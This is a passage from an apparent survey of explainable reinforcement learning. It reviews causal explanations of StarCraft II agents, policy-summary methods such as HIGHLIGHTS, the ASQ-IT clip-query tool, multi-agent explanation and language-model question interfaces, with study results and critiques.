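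Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025) go further in this direction in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*. In their system, a person and an agent build a house together in Minecraft. Afterwards, the person leads the review, replaying video from either point of view and typing questions to a language model that has records of what the agent saw and did.

Users who choose their own questions don't ask about faults they don't suspect. For example, a player who assumes the agent knows that bases can't heal won't check whether it does. Fixed questions prompt users to examine things they would otherwise skip. Because every assessor answers the same questions in writing, their assessments can also be compared or published with the agent.

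The evidence favours guiding newcomers when they check a particular decision for faults. It doesn't cover people who want to predict the agent's behaviour or decide when to rely on it, because the experiment measured neither. Dodge and colleagues now see explanation as a form of education, in which the right test depends on what people are supposed to learn.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. Dodge and colleagues suggest letting assessors pause the game at decisions they consider important and answer the fixed questions there. An interface could also mark the rows users have examined, so that they could search in any order and still see which rows they had missed.

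Another option is to return to the Army's practice of reviewing in groups. If each guided person had a 23% chance of finding any given fault, independently of the others, five people would together find about 73% of them. The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to miss the same difficult faults. Those five people would also file about 66 reports, and someone would have to work out which were right.

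## Answering why and why-not questions from a causal model

People who use AAR/AI have to explain the agent's actions themselves, using a search tree. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built a program that generates the explanation for them. A user watching a StarCraft II agent picks an action, asks "why?" or "why not?", and gets a sentence and a small diagram. To keep the answer short, the program follows cause and effect from the action to the reward and leaves out everything else. An MSX instead ranks features by how much they contribute, regardless of how they are connected.

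### A causal graph for StarCraft II

A *structural causal model* describes how variables affect one another. Some variables, called *exogenous*, get their values from outside the model. Each of the others, called *endogenous*, has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. In a diagram, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect.

We can use these equations to answer questions about *counterfactuals*, situations that did not happen. Suppose army size equals five times the number of supply depots plus four times the number of barracks. With one depot and two barracks, the army has 13 units. To find how large it would have been with three depots, we set depots to three, keep barracks at two and recalculate, which gives 23. A correlation alone wouldn't justify this step, because depots and army size might both increase simply as the game goes on.

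Madumal's group added the agent's actions and called the result an *action influence model*. Each arrow belongs to one action and applies only when the agent takes it. Their agent plays a reduced version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables:

| Action | Direct causes | Variables it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
| Build barracks | Workers | Barracks |
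| Train army units | Supply depots, barracks | Army size |
| Attack | Army size, health and location; enemy location | Enemy units destroyed, enemy buildings destroyed |

Depots limit army size, and barracks train the soldiers. The agent's reward comes from the two variables in the last row.

The researchers drew the arrows in the causal model by hand, and the program learned the equations while the agent trained. The program stored each step of play and used it to update only the equations for the action the agent took in that step. For example, a step in which the agent built a depot improved only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

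### From an action to its reward

The program answers "Why build a supply depot?" in four steps:

1. It finds the variable that the action changes directly, which is the number of depots.
2. It follows the arrows until they end at a reward. Depots lead to army size, which leads to destroyed units and buildings.
3. It keeps the first variable, the rewards and the variables just before the rewards, and drops anything in between.
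4. It looks up the current values and fills in a sentence template.

The agent builds a depot because more depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. The answer includes this goal because psychologists have found that goals matter most when people explain actions.

Step 3 is meant to keep long chains from overwhelming the user, but this chain is too short for the step to remove anything. It would matter more in Tug of War, where a chain might run from Marine buildings to surviving Marines, then to damage to the enemy's top base, and then to a win. The program would drop the surviving Marines, so a user who wanted to know whether they would reach the base would have to ask for the full chain.

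### Comparing the choice with another one

For a "why not" question, the program compares the actual situation with one that would favour the other action. In the researchers' example, the agent has 12 workers, one depot, two barracks and 22 army units. It builds a depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The counterfactual situation has three depots and is otherwise the same. The program discards whatever matches, leaving one depot against three. It replies that building a depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

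The reply leaves out both numbers, which are the most informative part of the comparison. A user would learn more from hearing that the agent has one depot and would choose barracks if it had three.

It is also unclear how the program arrives at three. Under the formal definition, the program should keep the causes of the rejected action at their current values and simulate that action's effects. Building barracks would change the number of barracks and then the army, but not the number of depots. The example seems to use the ideal number of depots at that moment instead.

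### Tests in six environments

Before involving people, Madumal and colleagues checked whether the learned equations could predict the agent's next action. The program compared each variable's predicted value with its actual value and predicted the action linked to the variable with the largest gap. This assumes that the agent will act to correct that variable. They tried three ways of learning the equations, and the table gives the best result for each environment.

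| Environment | Variables | Actions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 2 | 86.0% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 3 | 69.7% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 74.2% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 4 | 72.1% |
| Bipedal Walker | 14 | 4 | 56.9% |
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7% |

The model did worst on Bipedal Walker, where actions are continuous amounts of force instead of separate choices. In StarCraft II, simple linear equations did better than neural networks and trained in 0.14 seconds, compared with 3.33 seconds for the networks. The researchers acknowledge that assuming linear relationships is a strong simplification that may not work with many more variables.

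### A study with 120 people

Madumal's team then recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and split them into four groups of 30. The first group saw only video of the agent playing. The second also received explanations, based on a template by Khan's team, that name a variable the action is likely to increase. The third received causal explanations, and the fourth received a more detailed version that broke the agent's actions into smaller ones.

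Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips, and those who received explanations could ask as many questions as they liked. Finally, all participants watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none.

| Group | Average score (of 16) |
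|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |

The causal group did significantly better than the video group (p = .006) and the relevant-variable group (p = .034). The detailed-version group did not differ significantly from any other group. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the video group had learned very little that helped. When the researchers gave no credit for "I don't know", the causal group averaged the equivalent of about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight, and the video group 4.2.

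This result is better than the one for reward bars in the tank experiment, where no kind of explanation reliably improved predictions. But people also learned from the diagrams how the game works, for example that an army needs both depots and barracks. Most participants had little experience of StarCraft II, so some of the improvement may have come from understanding the game better rather than the agent. However, scores did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of their own experience.

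People also rated the explanations on four five-point scales. Causal explanations scored significantly higher than relevant-variable ones for being complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, but not for helping people understand (p = .316). They scored significantly higher than the video alone only for being sufficiently detailed (p = .039).

None of the four measures of trust differed significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent may not have played well enough to deserve trust. If it didn't, explanations that left trust unchanged would have done no harm.

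### A good reason, but perhaps not the agent's

The arrows in the graph describe the game, not the agent's network. Any agent that builds a depot in a given position gets the same "why" answer, even if it chose at random. Madumal's group conceded in a later paper that the equations model the environment, and so explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. Penney and colleagues drew the same distinction when commentators tried to explain AlphaStar's moves.

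An explanation like this can be true of the game without being sound, meaning faithful to the agent's reasoning, so it is a poor tool for finding the agent's faults. A causal graph of Tug of War would correctly show that Banelings can damage the enemy's top base, but it would not show that the 17-feature agent overestimated that damage.

The method would also be hard to scale up because it needs a separate equation for every variable that each action affects. In Tug of War, a designer would probably have to group the possible purchases into a few kinds to keep the number of equations manageable.

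### Naming the action that comes next

The later paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), tries to make the answers match the agent's behaviour more closely. The researchers first collected 240 explanations of StarCraft II agents written by 30 people. People most often mentioned the agent's actions and the state of the game, followed by something the agent would do later. One person wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers.

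Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water that freezes overnight, and the ice causes an accident the next day. The researchers call the later action that the current one makes possible the *distal* action. Participants may have mentioned such actions partly because they had just been asked to predict the agent's next move.

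The new program adds two learned parts to the hand-drawn graph. A small decision tree learns to imitate the agent, and a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal action. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a depot, but the tree would choose barracks if the agent had two or fewer. To answer "Why not barracks?", the program lowers the number of barracks until the tree's choice changes, then compares that number with the actual one. Another answer is that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the ideal 18 units and a larger army will enable it to attack.

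The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the causal equations in all six environments, by margins from 0.7 percentage points in Lunar Lander to 19 in Mountain Car. The tree only imitates the agent, so explanations drawn from it can give the wrong reasons even when it predicts the right action.

Ninety people then tried the explanations in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each person saw video alone in one scenario, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. The table shows the share of correct answers.

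| Scenario | Video only | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than video alone in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task. The original causal explanations did worse than in the first study. They were significantly better than video alone only in the fighting scenario (p = .019), and that difference narrowly missed significance in a second test (p = .056).

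The building task also differed in asking participants what *they* should do next to help the agent complete a series of structures. An explanation that names the action being made possible is close to an instruction for the next step, which may be why it helped so much. Such explanations would be useful from a teammate, but the improvement is weaker evidence that people understood the agent.

### Learning the arrows from play

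Both programs need a person to draw the graph, which Saulières identifies as a shortcoming. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, used a program to find the arrows from records of play. The program draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first still helps to predict the second when all the other variables are known.

Yu and colleagues tried this on a StarCraft II task in which the agent builds as many marines as it can in 15 minutes. The program correctly found that barracks require a supply depot and that marines come from barracks. It found no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. They explain that the agent had not built extra workers often enough to reveal the connection. A person drawing the graph would have added that arrow, which would have hidden the gap in the agent's experience.

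The agent also trained on games simulated with this causal model, so the explanations are more closely tied to how it learned, but a separate network still chooses its actions. The method couldn't handle the hundreds of variables in the original game data, so the researchers chose six.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue in *CausalXRL* that tying a causal graph's arrows to individual actions works poorly for real-time strategy games, because many units act at once. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy base also adds little to what viewers can already see. Their graphs for MicroRTS, a small research game, instead connect the counts of each type of unit and building. A program estimates how a change in one count affects another with the rest held fixed, and draws an arrow if nearly all its estimates have the same sign.

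Eight experienced players predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS, on different questions with and without the graphs. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graphs and four out of eight without them, even though in the second case they could look at earlier positions and a standard attribution chart. The result is promising, but the study is too small to establish much. One player thought a pair of negative arrows between two unit types was a contradiction until the experimenter explained that making more of one left less for the other.

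Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour, not a record of its internal reasoning. They also say that handling hundreds of variables remains difficult.

### Experimenting on the agent itself

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add small random changes to an agent's actions and record how its total reward responds. They use the results to learn a simple causal model of why the policy succeeds or fails, and tested this method on a pendulum and a robot that plays table tennis. The method needs actions that can be changed slightly, such as a motor force, so it doesn't suit choices like which kind of building to buy in a strategy game.

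*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) builds the causal model from the states, probabilities and rewards that a planning agent uses to calculate its policy, so the causes it identifies are parts of the agent's own computation. In a user study, people preferred these explanations to those from existing methods, but this preference doesn't show that they understood the agent better. The approach needs an explicit decision model, which a typical deep RL network doesn't provide.

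CAMEL, a system from the US research company Charles River Analytics, treats the agent as a black box. Its causal model runs from the situation to the agent's action, whereas Madumal's runs from the action to its results. The company's *From Tools to Trusted Teammates* gives an example in which a user asks why the agent attacked, and the system replies that the agent would have retreated if a particular enemy's health had been 50% higher.

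*Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) presents a playable version based on a real-time strategy game. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the StarCraft II task and the lessons from building the system. Two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of enemies, and the player can control both groups or hand one to the agent. Afterwards, the player can replay the game, select any of the agent's actions on a timeline and see which parts of the situation led to it. The display also highlights those parts on the map.

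Druce and colleagues first tried to explain an agent that played the maze game Amidar, but they could not produce sensible explanations. The agent played well, but its score collapsed after harmless changes such as removing enemies. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar positions, so it had no general reasons for them to explain.

Even with a good causal model, the program has to select which counterfactual to show. For example, an agent might have retreated if one enemy had been much healthier, or if three had been slightly healthier. Druce's group compares this to asking why some flowers died. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people blame only the gardener. The researchers found no general way to program that judgement.

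In their main user study, people played alone, with the agent, and with the agent again after seeing explanations. The explanations improved players' understanding and results, and the researchers found no significant improvement without them. The researchers had built faults into the agents for players to discover. For example, one agent stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter and the player had an odd number of marines. Some players learned the rule and lured enemies out of that quarter. Faults that an agent acquires in training are unlikely to follow such a simple rule, so they would probably be harder to explain.

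Participants also held on to mistaken ideas about the agent. Some said it was "scared of the big enemies", and others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. In response, the researchers showed participants clear examples of good and bad play. They also had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them before exploring on their own.

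## Letting users choose which moments of play to see

Druce and colleagues showed people clear examples of good and bad play to correct mistaken ideas about an agent. Someone has to find those examples among what can be thousands of mostly uneventful games. Some interfaces pick short clips automatically, and others let users describe the situations they want to watch. Either way, users watch what the agent does instead of reading its predictions, so a long list of features is less of a problem. However, a few minutes of video can show only a tiny part of how an agent plays.

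### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

A *policy summary* is a small set of clips meant to convey an agent's general behaviour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a program that builds one from the moments when the agent's choice matters most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If two roads take equally long, the choice between them has low importance. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the decision to leave the motorway has high importance.

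The program runs simulated games and keeps the most important states from them, up to a fixed number. It turns each state into a clip that includes the moments just before and after it. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

Suppose a Tug of War summary has room for two clips, and the program faces these three decisions in different games. The Q-values are invented.

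| Decision, in the order met | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to save for a pylon | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| How to stop four Immortals in the top lane | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| How to stop five Immortals in the top lane | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The first two decisions fill the summary. The third is more important than the pylon decision, which has the lowest score, so the program replaces the pylon clip with a clip of the third. The user then sees two almost identical defences of the top lane.

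A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids this by comparing each new state with the *most similar* one in the summary. The third decision is most like the second and scores higher, so it replaces the second, and the pylon clip stays. This version needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between the lists of numbers that describe two states.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and picked the one they would want to play for them. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice.

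The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with clips from the start of play. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random ones. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early.

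In the second experiment, 48 people also saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The diverse summaries did significantly better than the basic ones only for the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. Participants often explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent.

People's confidence did not reliably reflect how well they did. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS significantly outperformed random clips for only one pair of agents, and people were no more confident about that pair. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

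### Adding saliency maps or reward bars

A clip shows what an agent did but not why. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, added saliency maps to summaries of Pac-Man agents and found both possible benefits and limitations. A follow-up by some of the same researchers reported that the maps contributed little to people's understanding and were hard to interpret correctly. Playing the maps as video may have made this worse, because viewers had little time to examine details.

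The follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), replaced the maps with reward bars and the videos with still images. The researchers recruited 164 people for each of two games and, after screening, kept 127 for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. They split each game's participants into four groups. Two groups saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and two saw randomly sampled moments. One group of each kind also saw reward bars.

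The researchers had trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent, for example, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of two rewards each agent prioritized, or whether it gave them equal priority.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. Choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pac-Man. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference to the overall results in either game.

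Septon and colleagues argue that the combination did help when an agent's priorities were close together. The table shows the average success rate for the driving agent just described.

| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS moments |
|---|---|---|
| Video without reward bars | 18% | 26% |
| Still images with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

The combination did best, but the evidence that it beat the bars alone is weak because the 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal (41% to 69% for the combination, 34% to 54% for the bars).

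The task also favoured reward bars, because people had to say which reward mattered more to the agent and the bars show almost exactly that. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the question too well. Someone who wanted to know how an agent escapes from ghosts would probably learn more from the videos.

People in the driving study were no more confident or satisfied with the bars than without them, even though their answers were better.

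### Mistakes that look unimportant to the agent

HIGHLIGHTS calculates importance from the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. Suppose a Tug of War agent gives its best purchase a 97% chance of winning and its worst 94%, so the importance is only 0.03. If in fact only one purchase would save the agent's base, the summary will leave out one of the most important decisions in the game.

When the planning agent gave every purchase in its chart a 100% chance of winning, measuring the decision's importance over those purchases would have given zero, whether or not the agent was right.

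The formula is better at finding the opposite mistake, such as when the same agent gave very different estimates for two purchases that differed by a single Marine. A gap that wide would put the decision near the top of any summary, but viewers would need to see both estimates to recognise the problem.

Amir and Amir recognise that poorly trained agents may give states the wrong importance scores. This is a problem because people have most reason to examine those agents. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents, which would help unless the scores were all wrong in the same way.

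Another problem is that, with thousands of possible purchases, there may nearly always be a terrible one that the agent would never choose, so many routine decisions would look important. Huber's group instead measured the gap between the best and second-best actions in Pac-Man. In Tug of War, this measure would probably miss important decisions, because the top two purchases may be so similar that the gap is close to zero even when the base is about to fall. Comparing the best purchase in each lane might work better, but no one seems to have tested this.

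Methods that compare the values of separate actions must also be modified when actions are continuous, such as setting a steering angle. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that earlier summary methods relied on a list of discrete actions and proposes a different measure for comparing agents.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several other ways for a program to choose moments, including picking situations the agent rarely visits, decisions where it is unsure, and states with a higher or lower value than their neighbours. Looking just before sudden drops in the agent's estimated chance of winning, as Lam's group did in Tug of War, could catch some of the mistakes that HIGHLIGHTS misses. An agent that overestimates its chance of winning has to lower its estimate once its base starts to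 fall, and a user can work backwards from that drop to find the mistake.

### Searching recorded play

All these methods leave the choice of clips to the designer. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user describe a situation and see clips that match it. It needs only recordings of the agent, not the agent's Q-values, so it can find a mistake that the agent scores as unimportant.

In pilot studies, the researchers let people describe what they wanted in their own words. The requests were often too vague for a program to match, such as a frog that "takes time before jumping on a log". The final version uses menus with three parts:

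- **Start.** What must be true in the first frame, such as the agent's car being in lane 1 behind another car.
- **End.** What must be true in the last frame, such as the car being in lane 4.
- **Constraint.** What must happen in between, such as the car staying behind another car throughout, or no longer being behind one at some point.

For the driving game, the menus allow 30,000 different queries.

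Before anyone uses the system, a program labels every recorded frame with the conditions that hold in it. The program turns each query into a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a language for describing how things change over time, and converts that formula into a simple machine that reads the labels one frame at a time.

Suppose a user asks for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, and the recorded lanes are 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. The program reads forward until it has seen lane 1 and then later lane 4, at frame 6. It then reads backwards to the nearest frame in lane 1, frame 3. The clip runs from frame 3 to frame 6, and the search continues from frame 7. The program reads each recording at most twice, and a search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

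A Tug of War version could let users ask for games in which Immortals enter a lane with no Marine buildings and the base there later falls. An expert would first have to choose which conditions the menus offer, just as the designer of an ESP agent has to choose its features. Users of the driving version asked for conditions it lacked, such as the car's speed and its distance from other cars.

People can also misread the results. One participant added a destination lane to a query to see whether the agent could get there or would crash. The experimenter had to explain that the system returns only clips that match the query, so every clip would show the agent arriving. Similarly, a search for attacks that a Tug of War base survives would make any agent look good at defending. To test an ability, a user has to specify the starting situation and leave the outcome out of the query.

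### Finding a hidden trigger

Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people, excluded two, and gave the rest six multiple-choice questions that involved matching queries to clips or descriptions. About 90% of answers were correct on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from ignoring the constraint or confusing "behind" with "in front of".

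The second study tested whether ASQ-IT helped people find a fault in an agent. The researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for this trigger, eight with ASQ-IT and five with 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They watched two example videos and suggested triggers, then checked their suggestions using ASQ-IT or the clips.

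| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first ideas | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

Three of the four people in the HIGHLIGHTS group who started with the right idea gave it up for a more general one. They couldn't ask for the clips that would have shown which idea was right. One said that even a hundred videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, "because I need to refute".

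People using ASQ-IT could run that kind of test. One student searched for clips with the car in lane 2 and above another car, and saw the agent lose control. The student then searched for clips with the car above another car in any lane, and for clips with the car in lane 2 in any position. These comparisons ruled out lane 2 alone as the trigger.

The researchers see a clear advantage for ASQ-IT. The way participants worked supports this, but the final scores are weaker evidence. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would happen about 32% of the time. Amitai, who knew the answer, also sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud.

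The fault also suited the system, because users could select both parts of the trigger from its menus. If the agent had crashed only above a certain speed, nobody could have searched for the trigger directly. Three of the eight people who used ASQ-IT suggested explanations involving things like speed or changing lanes.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that users start with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression, then use queries to investigate. That way, users who don't know what to ask would have something to react to.

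### Summarising a team

A clip of a large battle in a real-time strategy game can be hard to follow because many units often act at once. In *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024) turned multi-unit play into short lists of team actions. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit.

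Their program stores the team's actions in a memory model that merges similar events. It then combines actions within each stretch of time, keeps the significant ones and removes repeats. In one winning game, four tanks fought their way to a target over 254 time steps. According to the paper's text, the program condensed this to 60 intervals, but the paper's table lists only 26. The tanks moved around for 56 steps, attacked enemies 1, 2, 0 and 3 in turn, and then travelled to the target.

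This is much easier to read than 254 steps for each of four tanks, but it leaves out why the tanks attacked enemy 1 first. The researchers asked people to rate gameplay videos, with and without explanations, for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. They report 86.67% agreement that the explanations were good for a simple battle and 83.33% for the longer mission, but don't say how many people took part. Each scenario seems to have had five games with six questions each. The two figures equal 26 and 25 out of 30, so the percentages may be shares of questions rather than of people. The survey didn't test whether participants could predict what the tanks would do.

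Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested what people had learned. The agents they studied work together, but each one sees only its immediate surroundings and follows its own policy, so no single record shows the order in which the whole team acted.

The researchers' program builds a diagram from the robots' separate records. Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and then helps robot 2 rescue a victim, and robot 3 puts out a fire. The diagram has an arrow from the rubble to the rescue, because robot 1's record shows that order. The fire has no arrow to or from either task, because no robot's record shows whether it came before or after them.

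For a rescue task with nine agents and seven jobs, these diagrams averaged eight boxes each, compared with 534 for a set of flowcharts made by an older method. This comparison favors the new method because each diagram covers one game, while the set of flowcharts covers 100. All 100 games produced different diagrams, so showing every game would take about 800 boxes. The interface in the user study showed only the three most common plans.

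Twenty people used both methods and, with each, answered six questions, such as whether one job always had to come before another. They got an average of 4.25 right with the diagrams and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. They rated the diagrams significantly higher only for completeness.

The program also answers questions about when agents do a job, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. To answer a "when" question, it looks for the shortest rule that separates the moments when the agents did the job from all the others. In the rescue example, the answer might be that the rubble *must* be cleared first and that the fire *may* need to be out.

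In a second study, 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with an older method's answers, which never included "may". This held for all three kinds of question, and they rated the new answers higher on every scale.

Those answers still describe patterns in recorded games. If the robots always happened to clear the rubble first, the program will list this as a requirement, even if they could have rescued the victim without doing so. The answers can also be very long. In a warehouse task with four agents and 19 jobs, the program's answers to "when" questions contained 153 conditions that *may* matter and none that *must*.

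## Asking about an agent's decisions in ordinary language

ASQ-IT uses menus because people's requests in their own words were too vague for a search program. Language models make typed questions more practical because they can interpret ordinary language. In the newest designs, a language model turns the user's question into a call to an existing explanation method, then puts the result into words. Users don't have to know which chart to open, but the model can misinterpret the question or misstate the result.

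### Following one question through the system

Suppose a Tug of War agent buys Banelings for the top lane while enemy Immortals approach its bottom base. A user pauses the game and types, "Why not defend the bottom lane?" The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.

1. **Interpretation.** The language model has to recognise a request for a comparison, identify the decision and choose an alternative purchase. The last part is the hardest, because many different purchases could count as defending. If the model picks a single Marine building when four are needed, the user will get a correct answer to the wrong question.
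2. **Computation.** A program looks up the agent's predictions for both purchases and uses integrated gradients to split the gap between their Q-values. The agent's choice has a value of 0.62 and four Marine buildings in the bottom lane have 0.55. Expected damage to the enemy's top base contributes +0.20 to the gap, the danger to the agent's own bottom base contributes −0.15, and everything else adds +0.02. The agent may be overestimating its attack.
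3. **Checking.** Software can confirm that the agent could afford the alternative and that the contributions add up to 0.07. It can't tell whether four Marine buildings were what the user had in mind, so the interface should show the user which purchase it compared.
4. **Reply.** The language model should write that the agent expected its attack on the top base to outweigh the danger to its bottom base. It might instead write that the bottom lane was not under serious threat. That sounds sensible, but it contradicts the −0.15.

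A user who sees only the final sentence cannot tell whether an error came from the agent's prediction or the language model's translation.

### TalkToAgent and its accuracy tests

*TalkToAgent* follows these steps for an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. Two other tanks drain into these tanks. The system gives a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, five roles. A *coordinator* picks the explanation method and an *explainer* describes the result. If the question calls for new code, a *coder* writes it, an *evaluator* checks that it does what the user asked, and a *debugger* suggests fixes.

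Users can ask which measurements mattered most, what rewards the agent expects, or what would happen if it behaved differently. They can also use vague words, such as asking for more "conservative" control. The coordinator then picks a number α between 0 and 1, and each new pump voltage moves only that fraction of the way from its previous value to the agent's choice. If the voltage starts at 2 and the agent keeps choosing 4, an α of 0.3 gives 2.6 at the first step and 3.02 at the second. An α of 0.7 would also count as conservative but would give 3.4 at the first step, so the answer depends on a value of α that the user may not have chosen.

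The researchers wrote 90 test questions covering five types of request and ran them ten times. With a few worked examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 chose the right type 97.5% of the time, or about two mistakes in 90. Without examples it scored 96.6%, and the smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 85.0%. GPT-4.1 also correctly filled in the details of every request, such as the time and the voltage. Most errors involved requests like "keep the same action", which fit more than one type.

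These are good results for the first step, but the questions came from people who knew what the system could do. The test of the last step was much weaker, because the researchers judged example replies themselves and did not run a user study. The evaluator checks code, not the explainer's text. The explainer also receives a description of the tanks and is told to relate its answer to how they work. This probably makes the replies more useful to an engineer, but it also lets the model give a physical reason that the agent's numbers don't support.

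The system would need more work before it could explain a Tug of War agent. Its researchers leave to future work any agent that chooses by comparing Q-values. Specifying one purchase among thousands is also much harder than specifying a pump voltage.

### A planning study with 131 people

The best evidence on whether conversation helps people comes from a study of planning tasks without RL agents. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's day. They could choose from 19 activities, each worth one to three points, but the day was too short to fit them all. The best possible plan scored 27. Participants had 15 minutes and earned a larger bonus for a higher score.

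A planning program checked whether each chosen set of activities was possible, and another program calculated the conflicts. For example, if a parent can't both cook dinner and drive the children to a match, those two activities form a conflict, and dropping either one resolves it. The full task had 224 conflicts.

One group of 65 people picked questions from a fixed list and got answers in a standard template. The other 66 could type their own questions or click on suggested ones, and GPT-4.1-mini translated the questions and worded the replies. The same program calculated the explanations for both groups.

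| Average per person | Templates | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Score (of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

Neither the scores nor the times differed significantly between the template and conversation groups. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of conversation on the score, calculated from the published figures, runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.8, so a large effect is unlikely. Nine people in the template group and ten in the conversation group found the best plan.

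The conversation group asked significantly fewer questions, partly because one question could cover many activities. Asking whether *any* other activity would fit triggered a separate calculation for each one, so 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 calculations. Tug of War users who asked why the agent hadn't spent all its money were asking this kind of question.

People in the conversation group also rated the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and for making the task easier. Those who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), a pattern that did not appear in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation benefits people who use it actively. But participants chose how much to ask, so the more motivated ones may have both asked more and planned better.

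In a pilot test, people struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added a feature that suggested one to three at a time. Participants took 61.7% of their questions from these suggestions. Similar suggestions might also help the Tug of War users who didn't explore the search tree on their own.

The researchers checked 100 of the conversation group's questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. Many of the 100 were probably questions the system had suggested, which should be easier for it to interpret than questions users worded themselves. In some of the failures, the system treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it without running the necessary calculation. The researchers did not measure whether the system's ordinary-language replies were correct.

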